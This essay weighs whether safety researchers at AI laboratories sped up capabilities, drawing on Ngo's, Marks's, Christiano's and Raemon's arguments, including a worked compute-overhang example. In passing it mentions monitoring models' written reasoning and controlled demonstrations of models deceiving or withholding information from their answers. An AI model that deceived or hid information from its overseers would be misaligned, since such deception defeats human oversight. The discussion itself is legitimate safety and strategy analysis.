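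Credibility is the hardest of the four to measure, but there is some testimony about it. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company wanted researchers who were asked about extinction to call such fears science fiction and say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, since "we have a team of expert researchers building it". The company was using its safety researchers as a reason not to discuss the danger those researchers worried about. Changing this took months of internal lobbying, mostly against middle managers. This is one person's memory, but it is specific, and the commenter had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

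Richard Ngo thinks Christiano lent OpenAI credibility in a similar way. Many of Christiano's predictions about AI came true, and people counted this in OpenAI's favour. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. Ngo adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

Sam Marks of Anthropic accepts that the problem is real. He imagines a recruiter telling a candidate that a capabilities job indirectly supports safety research like his. He still will not publicly disown the label "AI safety" because he prefers to write about technical matters he knows well and to stay out of disputes between groups.

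Credibility can also help safety. One commenter argues that campaigners for a pause benefit greatly from the laboratories' own warnings about extinction, and that without those warnings a senator would see the campaigners as complete outsiders. That seems right, and it makes the net effect harder to judge, because the same well-known name can help a company recruit engineers and help a campaigner get a hearing.

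### Why estimates of marginal effects bend

People usually defend work that might speed up AI by estimating its marginal effect, the difference that one more person or project makes. This requires imagining what would happen without the work. Ngo objects that there are many such scenarios and nobody can observe them, so a researcher who already wants a job can focus on the ones that make taking it look beneficial. Money, prestige and a wish to matter all encourage this.

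Other people could correct the error, but Ngo says the alignment community rarely did. Its members disliked conflict and gave powerful people the benefit of the doubt, so a weak argument for joining a laboratory could go unchallenged for years.

Ngo's account of the language-model push shows both the strength and the weakness of this kind of criticism. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to human-level AI than the company's reinforcement-learning approach. Safety researchers at all three leading companies then enlarged language models and added reinforcement learning to them. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere. But RLHF penalises a model for drifting far from its starting point, so a person could sincerely fear agents that learn everything by reinforcement and still accept RLHF. Christiano thought, though he was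 unsure, that a model trained with RLHF was probably no more dangerous than an equally useful one that had only learned to imitate.

Ngo is more convincing about long chains of justification. In the comments, he sorts research by its distance from the alignment problem. Type 1 work tackles the hard parts of the problem directly, type 2 is supposed to lead to more type 1, and type 3 is supposed to lead to more type 2. He illustrates this with a history he admits is very stylised, in which MIRI's theory was type 1, Christiano's work on RLHF was type 2, and Amodei's larger models, which would help people like Christiano, were type 3. He says people then came to treat all three as alignment research.

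Each additional link in such a chain makes a project less likely to lead to direct work on the problem. If each link has an even chance of holding, a type 2 project leads to such work half of the time and a type 3 project a quarter of the time. But the larger model is more capable as soon as it finishes training, whether or not anyone uses it to study alignment.

### When "someone else" reasons the same way

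Ngo points out that it is a weak excuse to say someone else would do the work anyway when that person is another safety researcher making the same excuse. A hypothetical example shows how much the mistake of relying on this excuse can matter.

Suppose a team has found a way to make models more capable. If the team keeps quiet, a rival will either publish the method 3 months later or keep quiet too, in which case the method becomes public after 24 months. If the team thinks the rival has a 90% chance of publishing, it expects its silence to delay the method's release by about 5 months (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 24).

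Suppose the rival has read the same essays and has the same worries. An argument that persuades the first team not to publish will often persuade the rival too. If the rival publishes in only 50% of the cases where the first team holds back, the expected delay is 13.5 months. The team that treated its rival's behavior as fixed underestimated the value of its own restraint by more than half.

One commenter doubts that human decisions are linked this closely and thinks ordinary causal reasoning is good enough for now. But most of the links Ngo has in mind are ordinary causes. People copy those they admire, and each person who takes a job at a lab makes it more acceptable for friends to do the same. The leading figures in these cases had many chances to influence each other because they had worked together, co-written papers or managed one another.

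Ngo compares reasoning about marginal effects to timing a stock market bubble. An investor who believes prices are far too high may still buy, planning to sell just before the crash. The plan depends on guessing what other investors will do, and many of them have the same plan. Everyone who buys also makes the bubble bigger.

His remedy is for researchers to assume they are choosing for many more people than themselves. One of his reasons is that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. A researcher who overestimates her influence makes a small, unnecessary sacrifice, while one who underestimates it is careless with something important.

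The rule is useful, but it does not settle what to do, because choosing for a whole group can also lead to the opposite advice. Another commenter imagined everyone who fears AI leaving the laboratories, and concluded that this would leave AI to people who don't fear it. To choose between the two pieces of advice, a person still has to estimate how much the worried staff improve what a laboratory does and how much they speed it up.

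Ngo would go further and treat appeals to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising an employer in public. The commenter who had pressed him on this preferred a community in which people try honestly to compare outcomes, knowing that some will fool themselves. He also thought a strict rule would exclude good plans. Nobody can avoid counterfactual estimates altogether, since even Ngo's advice to avoid the laboratories depends on a guess about who would fill the empty jobs. These estimates deserve more trust when people write them down before accepting a job.

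People can also reach different conclusions without deceiving themselves, so bias is not the only explanation for what they did. A person who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work will mind faster progress less than a person who expects humans to do it. The same is true of someone who cares more about how good the future is, if humanity survives, than about raising the chance of survival.

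Ngo argues that people who set out to advance alignment more than capabilities, and then mostly did the reverse, should not be trusted with more power on the strength of similar arguments. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he says he cannot do reliably. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to his post, quotes a list of current strategies that Ngo thinks repeat the mistake, including building automated alignment researchers and trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI.

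### Marks's reply

As the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, Marks is one of the people Ngo most wants to persuade. He says he would have made the same choices as Christiano and that he ought to change course if those choices made things worse, but he does not yet think they did.

His first reason is that useful alignment work will nearly always help sell AI. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, such as ignoring instructions or making things up. A method that solved the deeper problems would probably reduce these too. If so, a rule against helping products would exclude most of the methods that work, and RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT is weak evidence of whether RLHF was worth developing.

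Marks also thinks that forbidding certain questions harms science. The division between alignment and capabilities does not exist in nature, so a researcher who studies either will keep running into questions about the other. Some alignment researchers avoid those questions, and Marks believes their science is worse for it. Ngo replied that he does not want to forbid questions either, and that he welcomes research that explains surprising results, even when those results are relevant to capabilities.

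Marks says Ngo treats the safety gains as close to zero. Besides the restraint of current models, Marks lists two things that could have turned out worse. Models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can monitor it. They are also somewhat useful for tasks that no program can score, such as investigating how other AI systems behave. The world would be more dangerous if AI were very good at making money but useless for understanding AI.

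Ngo agrees that much has gone better than he expected, but attributes most of it to luck. The readable reasoning comes largely from building AI on language models, which Google and others were already training. Safety researchers therefore deserve only part of the credit for this benefit and, by the same logic, only part of the blame for the speed of language-model progress.

Ngo also compared the AI race to the arms build-up before the First World War, in which each country's reasons seemed sensible on their own. Marks replied that some people join a war effort to limit its harm. He gave the example of engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that their army will also fight better. Ngo liked the example and extended it. He imagined a peace movement that warns so vividly about modern weapons that governments open new research departments. The movement's leaders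 join these departments and design weapons so accurate that investors pour in money, until designing weapons is the normal career for someone who wants peace.

The story shows how an improvement meant to reduce harm can attract money to the thing it improves, roughly as RLHF did for chatbots. But it is unfair to AI in one respect, because an accurate shell is still meant to kill, whereas most people use AI for things that benefit them.

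### Compared with what?

Some of this disagreement arises because people compare the record with different alternatives without saying so. If there had been no alignment researchers at all, today's models would very likely be less well aligned. One commenter outlined the case that safety researchers' work at the laboratories drew people away from the hardest problems, but was unsure whether to accept it, and found it implausible that the whole community had left alignment worse off than if it had never existed. The record looks far worse when compared with a world in which the same people had refused to work on capabilities. One commenter roughly guessed that 90% of Anthropic's staff work on capabilities. If most of them had done alignment research instead, there could have been many more independent research groups and much larger safety teams elsewhere.

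It also matters whether one compares models at the same date or at the same level of capability. Safety researchers may have made a model of a given strength better aligned than it would otherwise have been, but also made it arrive a year earlier. Marks's examples concern the quality of the models and do not show that the improvement was worth the earlier arrival.

Christiano argues that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were working on AI risk then. Whether he is right depends on what made the field grow. Suppose researchers produced one useful result a week before the public noticed AI and 20 a week afterwards. If public attention caused that growth, attracting it a week earlier removes one of the slow weeks, and one result is lost. If the field would have grown at the same date anyway, dangerous AI arrives a week sooner while researchers are producing 20 results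 a week, so 20 are lost. ChatGPT surely drew many people into the field, which supports Christiano's view that the loss was small. Slow theoretical work and treaties got no such boost, so they lose a full week of progress.

### Problems that companies will solve anyway

Raemon, a regular contributor to LessWrong, makes a different argument, accepting that alignment work can be valuable and asking who should do it. The argument starts from a distinction by Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, between problems that company leaders and politicians can easily see and those they can't. A company whose chatbot insults customers will pay to stop it no matter who works there, but hardly any company will pay to find out whether a method of supervision would still work on a system much smarter than its supervisors.

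Raemon adds that solving a visible problem early may gain nothing. In his view, an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face will eventually make the danger obvious, and people will then have about the same amount of time to respond whenever it happens. But they can change how many years of thought have gone into the less visible problems by then. He grants that much of this thinking will lead to dead ends, but says it is useful to know them in advance. Unless someone has a specific argument to the contrary, he expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless".

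Another commenter replied that a problem can be visible enough for a company to work on it long before it is visible enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution.

Suppose a fault takes nine months to fix properly, and a company will delay its model's launch by only three. If researchers start when the fault appears, customers use the faulty model for six months. If they start six months earlier, the fix is ready at launch. But if the company would wait the full nine months, starting early only brings the launch forward by six months. Early work on visible problems is therefore more valuable when companies are less willing to delay a launch.

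The events of 2026 suggest they are not very patient. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for weeks and then resumed, and a new incident followed within a month. The problem was obvious enough to get money and attention, but it still did not get enough time.

The commenter accepts a weaker version of Raemon's argument, that the more visible a problem is, the more people will eventually work on it, and the less any one safety researcher adds. Making hidden problems visible is therefore especially valuable. He thinks most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do more good at an independent or government body that evaluates AI systems.

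Christiano thinks it would be unwise to go further and deliberately leave AI bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that paying tax stays painful and voters resist new taxes. This is a good argument against anyone who wants AI to keep its faults, but Raemon only wants safety researchers to leave fixing them to somebody else.

### The overhang argument

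Some people have argued that faster progress is itself good for safety because delay creates an overhang. If AI developers start late, chips will be cheaper, so they may move through the dangerous range of abilities much faster. Christiano thinks most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to that range, because the failures that matter appear only in those systems. On this view, an extra month late in development is worth more for safety than an extra month early on.

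The following invented example shows what the argument requires. Developers start with one unit of compute. At 100 units, models become strong enough for the most useful safety research, and at 10,000 they become dangerous. Developers who start now increase their compute tenfold each year. Those who start two years later have cheaper hardware and increase it about 32-fold. With *t* in years from now, the compute of each is:

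$$C_{\text{now}} = 10^{t} \qquad C_{\text{late}} = 10^{1.5(t-2)}$$

The early starters pass 100 units in year 2 and 10,000 in year 4, while the late starters pass them in years 3.3 and 4.7. Waiting therefore postpones the danger by 8 months but shortens the valuable period between the thresholds from 24 months to 16.

Put another way, the delay adds 16 months before the first threshold and removes 8 after it. It is a good trade if a month in the later period is worth less than two months in the earlier one, and a bad trade if it is worth more. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions about growth:

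| Assumption | Time before 100 units | Time from 100 to 10,000 | Arrival of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late growth is 32-fold | 16 months more | 8 months less | 8 months later |
| Late growth is 100-fold | 12 months more | 12 months less | Same date |
| Late growth is tenfold, no faster than early growth | 24 months more | No change | 24 months later |
| Late growth is 32-fold, and early success raises early growth to 32-fold after 100 units | 16 months more | No change | 16 months later |

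The argument is strongest in the second row, where waiting only moves time from the useful period to the less useful one. It fails completely in the last two rows, where the delay postpones the danger without losing any time near the end.

Cheaper chips alone do not justify the faster growth. If the price of compute halves every two years, the late starters can buy twice as much for the same money. With tenfold annual growth after that, they would reach both thresholds only about four months sooner than in the third row. To grow 32-fold a year, they would also need investors willing to raise spending much faster than the early starters' investors did.

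Christiano expected something like this. He thought that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush in when they saw their mistake. He also preferred that transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion rather than $1 billion, presumably because a company that has spent only $1 billion can easily spend ten times as much on the next run. He estimated that such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

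Events since then look more like the last row. ChatGPT led companies to build far more data centres, rather than using up a fixed supply of easy progress. Ngo quotes a comparison in which five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas. One commenter replies that chip factories are already at capacity, so extra money cannot produce chips much sooner. That may limit the effect for a few years, but money also pays for new factories.

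The argument is also easy to abuse. For example, Ngo remembers Sam Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce the danger of a compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of compute that Altman had given as a reason to hurry.

Ngo also sees an inconsistency in people who used the overhang argument and now expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without more chips. If they are right, their efforts to reduce the overhang only made this rapid improvement happen sooner. A defender of the argument replied that even this kind of progress would be slower with fewer chips, so it is still better for it to happen early. Another commenter pointed out that it now seems likely to happen just when hardware investment is rising fastest, which would make the timing about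 as bad as possible.

The defender's logic is right, but he concedes that the argument weakens if impressive models attract investment in hardware. Marks, who agrees with Christiano on most points, calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

They are more relevant to a pause now than they were to a delay in 2020. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. If they stopped training for a year but kept building, they would restart with far more compute than they had before. An agreement that also limited chips would largely avoid this.

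### Tests a researcher can apply

None of these arguments lets a researcher quantify a project's net effect, but several of the people involved have suggested simpler checks.

One way to judge the net effect is to ask whether people with no interest in safety would do the same work. Marks says this is often true of alignment work on commercial models, because a company can assign other engineers to it. If they would, the researcher adds little harm or benefit and could probably do more good elsewhere. Marks makes an exception for work done to gain experience. Safety researchers who have never worked on a commercial model may miss simple improvements and may not know how to install a new safeguard quickly when it matters.

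The answer can change over time. In 2017 few machine learning researchers thought that training on human judgements was practical, so Christiano's group added something by working on it. By 2023 every company with a chatbot had a reason to do it. Someone who joined the field then to improve RLHF could not justify the work on the same grounds as the people who started it.

Another check is to ask whether it would be good for every developer to have the result. Marks reasons that if he would be glad for all of Anthropic's rivals to know about his research, he is probably not doing it to help Anthropic win. A better defence against jailbreaks easily passes this check, but a cheaper way to train large models does not, at least for anyone who wants AI to slow down.

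Marks admits that he has been publishing less, which he calls "maybe a bad sign". Some of his recent work applies known techniques and is too dull to write up, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. The test is most informative for this last group, because the company's reluctance to publish suggests that the work is commercially useful. But the test mainly detects attempts to win a race. RLHF would have passed it in 2017, even though it made every company's models easier to sell.

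Researchers can also measure whether their work tracks general ability. In the discussion of Ngo's post, one of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* recommended that people report how strongly their safety benchmarks correlate with general ability instead of arguing about what counts as safety. Another commenter noted that calculating this takes little extra work when a company is already testing a new model. For a training method, the better check is to test the model before and after training, as Anthropic did for RLHF in 2022.

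Christiano adds that work on RLHF counts as alignment research only if its authors can name an important failure that it addresses. Making a chatbot's answers slightly more pleasant would not qualify. His examples of work that would qualify include work on cases where a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers, and small, controlled demonstrations of the kind of deception that could one day be catastrophic.

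All these checks apply to the work rather than the employer, so they don't cover the effects of moving skilled people to an employer or lending it credibility. To address those effects, Ngo suggests that individuals say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and announce it if those beliefs turn out to be false or they change their minds. For example, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2022 could have written that she would reconsider if it released a model ahead of everything its competitors offered. When Claude 3 came out in March 2024, her colleagues and critics could have asked her whether it met that condition.
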